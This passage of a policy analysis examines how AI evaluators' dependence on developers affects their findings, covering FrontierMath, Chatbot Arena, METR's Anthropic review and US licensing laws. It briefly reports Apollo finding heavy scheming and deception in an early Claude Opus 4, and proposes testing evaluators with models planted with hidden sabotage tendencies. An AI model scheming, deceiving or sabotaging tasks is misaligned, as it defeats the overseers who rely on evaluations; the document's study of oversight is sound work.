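- *The two main funders had opposing interests*. If the companies had punished the institute for an unwelcome result, they would have risked a return to "dueling, defensive science", in the words of a Health Effects Institute presentation.
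- *Funders did not choose the researchers*. They had a say over the board but not over its scientific committees. For the reanalysis, a panel of experts chose from thirteen teams that applied. It looked for conflicts on both sides, including advocacy about the new limits, close ties to the original researchers and work on the EPA's own scientific review.
- *The researchers had the evidence*. A written agreement gave them access to the original data while protecting the privacy of the people in the studies.
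- *The methods were public before the results*. The institute presented the plan for comment at its 1998 conference, which made it harder for anyone to change the analysis later to get a preferred answer.
- *Funders did not review the final text*. The institute's review committee did that instead. The original researchers could add comments but took no part in the reanalysis.

Companies still had some input, since a scientist from the oil company Mobil sat on an advisory board that commented on the plan and on early progress. The Health Effects Institute's *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2023) similarly lets sponsors comment on a draft call for research proposals, but doesn't let them review applications or decide who gets the money.

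In 2002, scientists found a problem in the statistical model behind most studies of daily changes in pollution and deaths, including a large national study that the Health Effects Institute had funded. The institute published revised results. This openness raises *q*, since outsiders are more likely to find an error if they can see how researchers reached their results.

We cannot tell from one success which rule mattered most, or whether the institute would have behaved the same way if the findings had threatened a particular sponsor. The reanalysis was about air pollution in general, and no company's engine passed or failed because of it. A report on a single developer's model would give that developer a much stronger reason to interfere.

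### What carries over to AI

The risk of losing a client also applies to AI evaluators, because one that specialises in frontier models has few other developers to work for. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out that developers would typically choose and pay their own verifiers under the main American proposals for licensed verification. That would put developers in much the same position as Gujarat's factories before the trial.

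The chance of exposure is much harder to estimate. The studies of pollution, bonds and medicine all had something to compare a report with, but AI has only partial equivalents.

| Field | What researchers could compare reports with | Nearest equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pollution audits | A second reading at the same place soon afterwards | A second team's test of the same model, if the developer allows it |
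| Bond ratings | Another agency's rating, or later defaults | Another evaluator's report, or later incidents, which may stay secret |
| Medical research | Many trials of similar products with different funders | A large set of comparable evaluations with different funders, which does not yet exist |
| Air-pollution research | A fresh analysis of the original data | A fresh analysis of test transcripts, if the developer releases them |

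Suppose an evaluator reports that a model is unlikely to help anyone build a biological weapon. If nobody builds one, the report may have been right, or there may just have been good luck. If somebody does, the evaluator can reply that it said "unlikely", not "impossible", or that the developer had changed the model since the test. Kalkar and colleagues recommend that a finding apply only to a particular version and use of a system, and that evaluators reassess the system after an update. This is sensible, because a small change can make an old result misleading, but it also makes it harder to prove that an assessor was wrong.

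Some narrower claims are easier to check, because a second team could repeat a random sample of an evaluator's tests, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, and compare the scores. This would catch invented results and careless work, but not a test that was too easy, since both teams would get the same reassuring score. The medical evidence suggests that bias in test design deserves at least as much attention as false data.

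The Health Effects Institute's rules would need to work much faster for AI. Its reanalysis was published about three years after Harvard requested it, and a developer would probably have replaced the model by then. AI also has no close equivalent of the EPA, a public funder that has interests opposed to the companies' and can set limits. Gujarat's dirtiest factories cut their pollution because they expected the regulator to act on an honest report, whereas most frontier developers in the United States could receive a bad report and continue as before.

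A pooled fund could reduce an AI evaluator's fear of losing a client even if there were no agreed way to show that a report was false. But the fund could not then pay evaluators more for accuracy, as Gujarat did in the trial's second year, because its administrator would have no reliable measurement to compare their reports with.

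## Has dependence on developers affected what AI evaluators do and report?

Nobody seems to have run an experiment like Gujarat's on AI evaluators. The evidence consists of individual cases, most of which have more than one plausible explanation. Dependence might change an evaluator's conclusion, or it might lead the evaluator to soften its wording, avoid a question or publish less of its evidence.

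### OpenAI and FrontierMath

In November 2024 Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard, unpublished mathematics problems. The best models at the time solved fewer than 2 per cent of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25 per cent. Epoch first acknowledged OpenAI's support for the benchmark around the same time, in a revised version of its paper. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about that support.

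A contractor complained about this in January 2025 on the online forum LessWrong. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing OpenAI's role until around the o3 launch, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. He confirmed that OpenAI had many of the problems and solutions, and said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them. Epoch later explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. Epoch was preparing a set of 50 for which OpenAI would get the questions but not the answers.

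OpenAI's money clearly affected what Epoch disclosed, because the contract required silence. It is much less clear that the money affected any score. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said he believed OpenAI's result but could not vouch for it until Epoch had run its own test. The public version of o3 scored about 10 per cent when Epoch tested it in April 2025. This was not the model OpenAI had tested in December, the two tests used different sets of problems, and OpenAI had probably let its model use more computing power. The difference between the two results therefore doesn't prove that OpenAI had trained on the answers.

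Epoch published the lower score even though OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. It also withheld some problems in a harder set, Tier 4, from OpenAI. In early 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solved a larger share of the withheld problems than of those OpenAI had seen, which is the opposite of what one would expect if OpenAI had trained the model on the answers. But even without training on the answers, a developer can benefit from seeing a benchmark because it learns what kinds of problem to train its models on, an advantage OpenAI's competitors did not have.

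Epoch promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they started work. Withholding some problems from OpenAI is probably the more useful reform, since it lets Epoch check for an unfair advantage without relying on OpenAI's word.

### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Its operators turn the votes into a ranking that developers often cite when they launch a model. The site began as an academic project at Berkeley and later became a company, LMArena. The site depends on developers to supply the models, and a ranking without the best-known ones would interest few people.

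In April 2025 Singh and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Chatbot Arena's practices favoured a few large developers. They found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4. A developer that did this could publish only the variant that scored best. They also estimated that Google had received 19.2 per cent of the site's data and OpenAI 20.4 per cent, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7 per cent.

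Private testing can inflate a score even when every vote is honest. Suppose a developer submits 27 equally good variants, and random variation in the votes typically moves a score by about 10 points (one standard deviation). The highest-scoring one will then appear about 20 points better than it is. A developer that submits a single model gets no boost on average.

Training on Arena data could also help a model rank higher. In one of the researchers' experiments, adding this data to a model's training raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. The test used questions similar to the Arena's, so the experiment shows that a developer can train for this kind of contest, but not that any company raised its ranking this way.

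LMArena replied that its policy on private testing was public and that any developer could submit more models. It also disputed some of the figures and said that a released model's score came from fresh votes. Fresh votes answer much of the objection about luck, because a lucky variant's score should fall once new people vote on it. They do not help if the developer has chosen a variant that suits voters' tastes, perhaps because it is chattier, but is no better at other work.

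Meta did something close to this with Llama 4. It submitted a version tuned for conversation, which reached second place, but released a different version that ranked far lower. Although LMArena depends on developers, it publicly criticised Meta for not making the difference clearer and changed its rules.

The unequal treatment could also have innocent explanations, since large developers produce more models and users want to try the strongest ones. Several of the critics worked at Cohere, whose models also compete on the site, so they had their own interest in the matter. Still, the rules gave well-resourced developers an advantage that readers of the ranking could not see. LMArena could have reduced this advantage by publishing how many variants each developer had tested.

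### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Evaluators also depend on company employees who are willing to explain what the company's records mean. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

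Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said the company had told him it fired him for how he communicated with METR, but had given no details and put nothing in writing. He added that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

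OpenAI said all three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI's research leaders said a thorough investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers' open letter described. They also said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They did not describe the breach, because the company generally keeps employment matters private.

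Outsiders cannot tell from the public statements whether OpenAI had a legitimate reason to fire the three researchers. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which people familiar with the matter said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with a safety organisation. OpenAI could have had a legitimate reason to act if they had shared something METR had no right to see, but the dismissals would look much more like punishment for cooperating if they had only answered METR's questions. The two cases overlap, because employees may not always know which answers are allowed when almost everything they work on is confidential.

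The dismissals could discourage cooperation whichever account is right. CNBC quoted a post in which Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. This is one side's description, but people would plausibly become more careful after seeing OpenAI's main contact with METR escorted from the building.

Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. It did not, and METR was among the four assessors it named in November. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo does restrict contact with staff, but OpenAI might have wanted such rules anyway to protect its secrets. To show that the dismissals changed what evaluators learn, someone would need to compare how freely staff spoke before and after October.

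### METR's report on Anthropic

METR's November report on Anthropic is the most detailed example of an evaluator publishing a serious finding about a developer it depends on. METR studied how much AI was speeding up AI research, because rapid self-reinforcing progress could produce dangerous capabilities before anyone was ready for them. It worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took no payment, but relied on the company for all the internal evidence.

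Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing and the efficiency of training, staff surveys and about 15 interviews with key employees. Anthropic ruled out especially sensitive interview topics in advance and withheld information in a few cases, according to passages from METR's report that Mowshowitz quotes. METR did not run the unreleased models itself. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that METR had not asked to, so this may have been METR's choice.

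METR measured Anthropic's progress using an index that combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic had adapted the index from one of Epoch AI's. METR estimated that the score had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Anthropic had given a figure of 1.7 in its technical report on a model called Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR knew three of these models only as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and Anthropic had finished training them between July and October. An evaluator that could use only public models would have missed part of the acceleration.

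METR then combined the index with its other evidence. Most of the staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The team still had significant disagreements, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, which includes part of the report in German translation.

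METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from a faster increase in computing power, which would have been the obvious explanation. It estimated that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October, but stressed that this number was very uncertain. Other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. People were still directing the research and using AI mainly as an assistant.

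Anthropic's employees gave much larger figures. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, users of the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. An engineer who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for an experiment to finish, and people often misjudge how long a task would have taken without help.

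METR found no major obstacle, such as a shortage of data or computing power, that would stop further progress within a year. It was not confident about this, because its view had changed several times as it got more information. It also explained how its main estimate could be wrong. The index favours tasks with answers that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work, and Anthropic's early progress may have been unusually slow. But some growth rates had risen again recently, so METR could have underestimated the current pace.

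### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic said in September that it had seen no sustained doubling in the pace of progress attributable to AI. METR's estimate that the pace had roughly doubled covers acceleration from every cause. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). METR's central estimates are therefore consistent with Anthropic's statement, although their uncertainty is wide enough to allow a doubling from AI alone. Anthropic also specified a "sustained" doubling, and a few months of fast progress might not qualify.

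| Estimate of speed-up | Who made it | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | Anthropic, for Haiku 5.5 | Growth in benchmark scores, without the newest unreleased models |
| 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) | METR | Growth in benchmark scores, including those models |
| About 2 times (perhaps 1.3 or 3) | METR | Overall judgement about progress on well-specified tasks, from all causes |
| Just under 2 times | Anthropic, in a private August report | How much AI was speeding up its research |
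| About 12 times | Anthropic's employees | Their own productivity with the best internal model |

METR criticized Anthropic's August risk report more sharply. The public version described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate slightly below two but said a factor above two seemed plausible. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. ETV Bharat quotes METR as concluding that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

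This matters because Anthropic has set thresholds for taking further precautions as AI speeds up its research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz, saying that Anthropic seemed to have already passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", based on her reading of her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy.

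### Were the findings unwelcome?

A developer has no reason to punish an evaluator for a welcome finding. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who defended the redactions, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Anthropic's chief executive had already argued that AI was helping to build its successors and that the industry should slow down, and METR's main estimate supported his case. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and some investors might see faster progress as a reason to buy them. The estimate is therefore weaker evidence of METR's independence than it first appears.

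The finding that Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration is better evidence. It concerned the company's own account of a risk and appeared in the same month as the planned share sale. METR published it even though six of its staff had started work inside Anthropic three weeks earlier and would need the company's cooperation.

Earlier, in May, METR (2026) had also criticised Anthropic, finding that the section on automated research in the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic then planned changes to the report, and METR issued a second review that took the planned changes into account. METR published both reviews, with an appendix on how they differed, so readers could still see the original criticism.

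Anthropic gave METR much more access after that, so METR's chance of losing Anthropic as a client after a bad report, one of the terms in the honesty condition, seems to have been low. Anthropic's chief executive had publicly named METR as a suitable evaluator, and dropping it would have been embarrassing. The chance may be higher for a less prominent evaluator.

### Criticism from paid evaluators

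METR takes no fees, so its reports are not evidence of whether payment affects what evaluators report. Apollo Research is a better test because it generally charges for its work. OpenAI included Apollo's unflattering findings about o1 in its own safety report. In 2025, Apollo tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and found so much scheming and deception that it advised Anthropic not to release that version, even internally.

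Anthropic published Apollo's advice in its safety report on the model. The company said that it had since fixed a training problem that explained some of the behaviour, and that the tests had put the model in extreme situations. By the time the public learned of the advice, Anthropic could present the problem as a fault in an early version, so the disclosure harmed the company less than the same advice about the finished model would have. Apollo had still given a customer very unwelcome advice.

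These examples show that evaluators can criticise companies they depend on, but not how often they hold back. A finding that an evaluator dropped, or that a developer persuaded it not to publish, would leave little trace. The evaluators with the strongest reputations may also be the most willing to risk their relationship with a developer, so their behaviour may be a poor guide to that of newer firms with few customers.

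### Conclusions, emphasis and the choice of questions

None of these cases shows an evaluator changing its main conclusion to please a developer. The evidence that dependence has affected what evaluators emphasize is stronger, because Wijk and colleagues acknowledged such an effect in their Hugging Face report. Other evaluators may feel the same pressure without saying so.

Developers most visibly influence which questions evaluators can investigate. OpenAI left its safeguards out of the Hugging Face investigation, and Anthropic excluded the most sensitive topics from METR's interviews. These limits may protect legitimate secrets, but they also mean that a finding of no problems can cover less than readers assume.

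Dependence may also affect which models evaluators choose to assess. Of the 22 risk assessments on a list METR compiled before its November reports, 19 are marked as partnerships with companies and three as having no company involvement. All three concerned models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. Anyone can download those models, whereas a thorough test of an unreleased American model requires its developer's help. This is a simpler explanation for the pattern than dependence on American companies, though dependence could also explain it.

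The prospect of better access could also affect an evaluator. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. According to Reuters, Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after this review. SecureBio therefore stands to gain if Anthropic decides that the review went smoothly. Nothing suggests that SecureBio has softened its work, and there is a good case for building trust gradually.

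### What readers can check

METR's report on Anthropic was about 100 pages long before redaction. The redactions removed, among other things, the analysis of what might slow progress. The public version included a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to fit it together. Readers might have drawn different conclusions from that evidence.

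The redactions do not necessarily make Anthropic look better. Mowshowitz took METR to be implying that the private evidence made a stronger case for acceleration than the public report could. If he is right, the redactions hid support for a worrying conclusion, though redactions could just as easily hide reasons for doubt. He suggested that Congress subpoena the full report, which would at least let someone other than METR and Anthropic examine the evidence.

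A few weeks before the report came out, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that an evaluator's judgement is a poor substitute for evidence. Writing in a personal capacity, she explained that an auditor can verify a company's accounts because accountants broadly agree on how to measure profit, but researchers have not agreed on how to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Experts need to see the evidence and argue about it before anyone can write reliable standards.

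METR's earlier review had a similar limitation, though Anthropic had requested no specific redactions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic's February report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR could ask about this evidence, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. The public could neither see the evidence nor ask about it, so readers could not check METR's reasoning against it.

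### What a proper comparison would need

There appears to be no controlled comparison of paid and unpaid AI evaluators. Comparing Apollo's published reports with METR's would not show the effect of payment, because Apollo mostly looks for scheming, while METR has concentrated on what models can do and how fast they are improving. Their reports would differ even if nobody paid either of them. METR also receives free tokens and access, so it is not fully independent of developers.

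In a fair test, several evaluators would examine the same version of a model with the same time, tools and access, and the developer would pay only some of them, chosen at random. The right answers would also have to be known, so a government institute or a group of researchers could train models with hidden faults, such as a tendency to sabotage certain tasks, and record the faults before the evaluators started. They could then count how many faults the evaluators paid by the developer and the other evaluators each found and reported.

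Such a test would have to be large. If unpaid evaluators reported 80 per cent of the hidden faults and paid ones 60 per cent, researchers would need about 80 separate evaluations in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards. METR's list contains only 22 assessments from three and a half years. Short exercises, each with one hidden fault, would be more practical than full assessments, though evaluators might behave better if they knew that someone had planted a fault and would check.

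Developers and evaluators could provide some useful data without an experiment. They could list every evaluation in a public register when they agree to it, including the fee, the questions and the access promised, so that outsiders would notice if a report never appeared. An archive could keep the evaluator's draft as it was before the developer commented, and researchers bound by confidentiality could compare it with the published version. The register should also record whether the developer hired the evaluator again. After enough evaluations, researchers could estimate how much an unfavourable report reduces an evaluator's chance of further work.

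## How could evaluators be chosen and paid so that they stay independent?

Legislators are already writing rules for AI evaluators, although nobody yet has good data on how payment affects evaluators. Legislators can choose among six main arrangements, which differ in who selects the evaluator, who pays, who sees the findings and who can remove the evaluator. The table gives the typical answers for each arrangement, though a real scheme may combine several.

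| Arrangement | Who selects | Who pays | Who sees the findings | Who can remove the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses under conflict rules | The developer | The developer | The developer, and others if the contract or the law says so | The developer |
| Evaluator lives on donations | Evaluator and developer, by agreement | Donors | The developer, and the public after redactions | The developer, by ending access; donors, by ending support |
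| Government licenses evaluators | The developer, from a list | The developer | The developer and the government | The government, by revoking the licence; often the developer too |
| Pooled fund | An administrator | All the companies covered | The developer and an oversight body; the public gets a summary | The oversight body |
| Liability insurance | The insurer | The developer, through its premiums | The insurer | The insurer; the developer, by changing insurers |
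| Public institute | The government | Taxpayers, or companies through fees | The government, which decides what to publish | The government; the developer too, if access is voluntary |

### The developer chooses, but conflict rules apply

The smallest change would let developers keep choosing and paying their evaluators but restrict other ties between them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors disclose their financial relationships, that standard terms of engagement make it harder to shop for a favourable auditor, and that people moving between developers and auditors observe a waiting period. The paper's many co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo, Transluce and Fathom, so people in the field helped write the proposed rules that would govern them.

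Kalkar and colleagues support a rule that would keep people off an evaluation if they or their immediate family own shares in the company being evaluated. They would also ban evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate, much as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act restricts what financial auditors can sell to their clients. That ban might affect Apollo if it sold monitoring tools to a developer whose models it tests. Neither rule would cover an evaluator's investors, who may own shares in the same developers.

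Another option is to cap the share of an evaluator's income that can come from one client. This would address Koivula and Tlaie's worry about evaluators that rely on regular contracts from a single AI company. But there are few frontier developers, and under a 15 per cent cap, an evaluator with no other income would need at least seven clients.

California has put some conflict-of-interest rules for AI auditors into law. From 2029, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) requires auditors to register with the state before they can audit the controls that state law requires for AI systems. A registered auditor cannot review its own work or assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for the subject matter as an employee of the audited company in the previous 12 months. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead.

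The law forbids individual auditors from seeking a job with the company while they are auditing it. An earlier version would also have stopped them from accepting one for 12 months afterwards, but legislators removed this. An auditor could therefore finish a lenient audit and immediately ask the company for a job. Under the law, reasonable pay for an audit is not in itself a conflict of interest.

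The main attraction of this arrangement is speed, because developers have the money and nobody has to build a new institution first. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show secrets to financial auditors, security testers and potential buyers under controlled terms. They also propose four "AI Assurance Levels", which would show how far an auditor had relied on the company's word. The first level is about the best that anyone does now. They recommend it for frontier AI in general, and the second level for the leading developers. If reports had to state their level, a developer that hired an undemanding auditor would find it harder to pass off a light review as a thorough one.

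Conflict rules can keep consulting income and shares from influencing an evaluator, but they do not stop a developer from hiring someone else next year. An evaluator that writes an unfavourable report could still lose the client. Brundage and colleagues accept that this is a problem and call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

### Evaluators that refuse fees

METR avoids the risk of losing fees by not charging any. Donors can also fund work that no developer would commission, and can do so before any law exists. But Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropic money too unpredictable and scarce to support evaluation on the scale AI needs. METR's recent fundraising success weakens the objection about scarcity in its own case, but newer evaluators may struggle to raise as much.

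An endowment would make an evaluator's income more predictable, but it would have to be large. An evaluator that spent $20 million a year and withdrew 4 per cent of its endowment annually would need $500 million.

Meta tried a smaller version of this for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about what users can post. It put an initial $130 million, intended to last six years, into an irrevocable trust. The trust holds the board members' contracts, and nobody, including Meta, can end one early without the consent of a separate group of trustees. But as Kalkar and colleagues note, the board still depends on Meta to top up the trust, so this protection weakens as the money runs down.

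Donors also influence which questions evaluators study. A donor who worries about human extinction is more likely to pay for tests of dangerous capabilities than for tests of software that screens job applicants. Evaluators funded by donations still depend on developers for access to unreleased models. A developer would be embarrassed to cut off METR, but a newer evaluator would have less protection.

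### Governments license the evaluators

Under a licensing scheme, the government sets safety outcomes and licenses independent verification organizations (IVOs) to check whether developers achieve them. AI Frontiers describes two influential versions. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposes "regulatory markets", in which developers must pay government-licensed private regulators to oversee them. The policy writer Dean Ball calls his version "private governance" and compares it to bank supervision. Fathom turned Ball's idea into model legislation.

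Supporters of private verifiers argue that government agencies understand frontier AI less well than its developers do, and that fixed rules soon go out of date. Private verifiers are closer to the technology and have to compete for business, which should push them to keep their methods current.

IVOs would compete for developers' business, so a lenient one might attract more clients, as AI Frontiers objects. A Fathom author replied in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* that the government, not the company, would decide how much risk is acceptable. IVOs could then compete on price and skill but not on how safe a model has to be.

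The strength of this reply depends on how precise the government's standard is. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that would create a national licensing scheme, would require safeguards that ensure a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest IVOs could easily disagree about whether a model meets that standard, and a developer could hire whichever one expected the larger benefits.

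The bill would create two duties:

- *An annual audit*. A frontier developer would need an outside auditor to check whether it had followed its own published safety framework. This duty would apply if, over three years, the developer had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
- *Continuing assessment by an IVO*. A developer with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years would also have to retain a licensed IVO. The IVO would judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough, and report at least every six months.

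The developer could pay its annual auditor, but could not pay more for a better result, and neither could have a financial interest in the other. An independent verification organization would be entitled to the unredacted records, systems and staff that it reasonably needed. It would have to describe any important limits on its access, and send its report to the developer and the Department of Commerce at the same time. Sending the report to both at once would improve on current practice, because the developer could not redact it before the government read it.

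The public would see less. The developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy of the annual audit, and the IVO's reports would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925* (2026).

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the IVOs. Applicants would propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the Under Secretary would decide whether these were adequate. An IVO would lose its licence if it stopped being independent of the AI industry. It would also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the fault and recommended a fix that the developer failed to make.

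This threat would greatly increase *L*, the cost of exposure in the honesty condition, because an IVO without a licence would lose every client that needed a licensed assessor. But the exception might encourage IVOs to protect themselves by listing every fault they could think of, making it harder for the government to tell which warnings were serious.

Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the bill. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) explains that the bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a broader draft that two of the sponsors released in June. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July, and it lists no further action as of early September. In October, Kalkar and colleagues still described the bill as introduced but not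 passed.

### What the state laws require

California's governor signed an amended version of SB 813 on 9 September 2026, although AI Frontiers had reported that the bill had failed. The bill was originally more ambitious. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the bill's source and describes a version that would have created a state commission on AI safety. According to AI Frontiers, the bill would also have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of an accredited private organisation.

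The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to set criteria for IVOs and procedures for suspending them. An IVO can charge a market rate to the company it assesses, but the fee cannot depend on the result. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed one of the state's standards would be relevant evidence but would not settle the case.

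SB 813 does not require developers to use an IVO, and the office of its author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls it a voluntary framework. IVOs must report every year on their methods and on relevant changes in their funding, but the law does not require them to publish their findings, so Californians could learn who had been paying an IVO without learning whether the models it assessed were safe.

Connecticut's HB 5222 sets up a pilot in which the Department of Consumer Protection can approve up to five IVOs. A company that passes an assessment gets some help if someone sues it, but not immunity. This may encourage companies to volunteer, but it also gives them a reason to prefer an IVO that is likely to pass them.

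Illinois' SB 315 is the only one of these state laws that requires frontier developers to undergo an outside assessment. Kalkar and colleagues report that the law requires auditors to be competent and "financially independent" of frontier companies but names no body to designate them. Each developer will presumably choose its own auditor. If the developer also pays, it could matter a lot whether an auditor that earns most of its income from one developer counts as financially independent.

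| Law or bill | Status | Is evaluation compulsory? | Does the developer pick its evaluator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026; state criteria due by January 2028 | No | Yes, if it wants an assessment |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026; registration from 2029 | No, but auditors must register | Yes; the law assigns nobody |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026; audits from 2028 | Yes, every year for large frontier developers | Apparently, since no public body assigns auditors |
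| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted spring 2026 | No | Yes, from up to five approved IVOs |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Introduced July 2026 and referred to committees | Yes, for developers above the spending and revenue thresholds | Yes; the largest must also use a licensed IVO |

Other states are further behind. Virginia has ordered a study of whether IVOs would be useful, and an Ohio bill would create a voluntary licence and let each IVO decide which risks to assess. In all these places, legislators have paid more attention to who is qualified to evaluate a developer than to who should choose the evaluator.

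### What Anthropic and OpenAI have proposed

Both companies published proposals for federal oversight around the start of June 2026. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* compares them with the Great American AI Act. Fathom advocates IVOs and tends to rate each proposal by how closely it resembles its own model, but the differences it describes are important.

| Question | House draft of June 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
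|---|---|---|---|
| Who would assess developers? | IVOs with a licence from CAISI | Qualified outside evaluators, with licensing and pooled funding | An outside auditor that the developer retains |
| What would CAISI set? | Safety outcomes | Safety outcomes | Audit methods |
| What could the government do about a dangerous model? | Attorneys general could ask a court to act | Block or deter its release | Give advice |

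Anthropic's proposal would take more control away from developers than OpenAI's. It includes safeguards against shopping for lenient evaluators, and a pooled fund would fit with the company's statement that its payments to Faculty should not be a long-term model. OpenAI's proposal would change less for developers, since they would choose the auditor and the government could not use the findings to block a release. It would at least give auditors common methods, making their reports easier to compare.

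Anthropic's later position seems narrower. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a draft bill that Anthropic floated to Congress in October would let the government act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. METR's finding that Anthropic's public report understated how fast AI was accelerating its research would probably not qualify. A high threshold limits political interference in ordinary product launches, but a developer could receive several worrying reports before the government could act.

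A national law could spare both companies from following different rules in each state, and compulsory assessments would impose costs on their competitors too. These interests do not make their proposals bad, but they are a reason to look closely at the clauses on who selects the evaluator and what happens after an unfavorable report.

### A pooled fund assigns the evaluator

In 2025, Koivula and Tlaie suggested a pooled fund to which each leading company would contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, so the fund would grow with the industry. They estimated this would be $10–50 million per company, comparable to what large American companies pay for a financial audit. But a developer that rents its computing might report little capital spending, so the formula would need to cover rented computing too.

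The fund would choose and pay the evaluators, and rotate them after a set period with one company. It would also give them a protected way to report attempts to interfere with their work.

This plan is weak because it relies on the companies' consent. Koivula and Tlaie hoped that the Frontier Model Forum, which belongs to the developers, would start the fund, perhaps by expanding its AI Safety Fund. They proposed that an independent nonprofit run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society, which would keep the companies from choosing evaluators. But the companies could still stop contributing if they disliked the results.

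Kalkar and colleagues would make the payments compulsory. Their design divides the work between two bodies. An oversight body would decide which IVOs are qualified and check the quality of their work. A fund administrator, within the oversight body but with its own governance, would collect fees, assign the IVOs and pay them. Neither the companies nor the IVOs could help to govern the administrator. It would divide its money among five accounts:

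- *Core verification* would pay for the evaluations themselves.
- *A protected reserve* would pay for repeat tests, incident response and second opinions. Neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto this work.
- *Shared methods and new entrants* would fund training, better tests and grants that help new evaluators to start.
- *Public reporting* would pay for publishing findings from many evaluations together.
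- *Administration and oversight* would cover security, appeals and the audit of the fund's own accounts.

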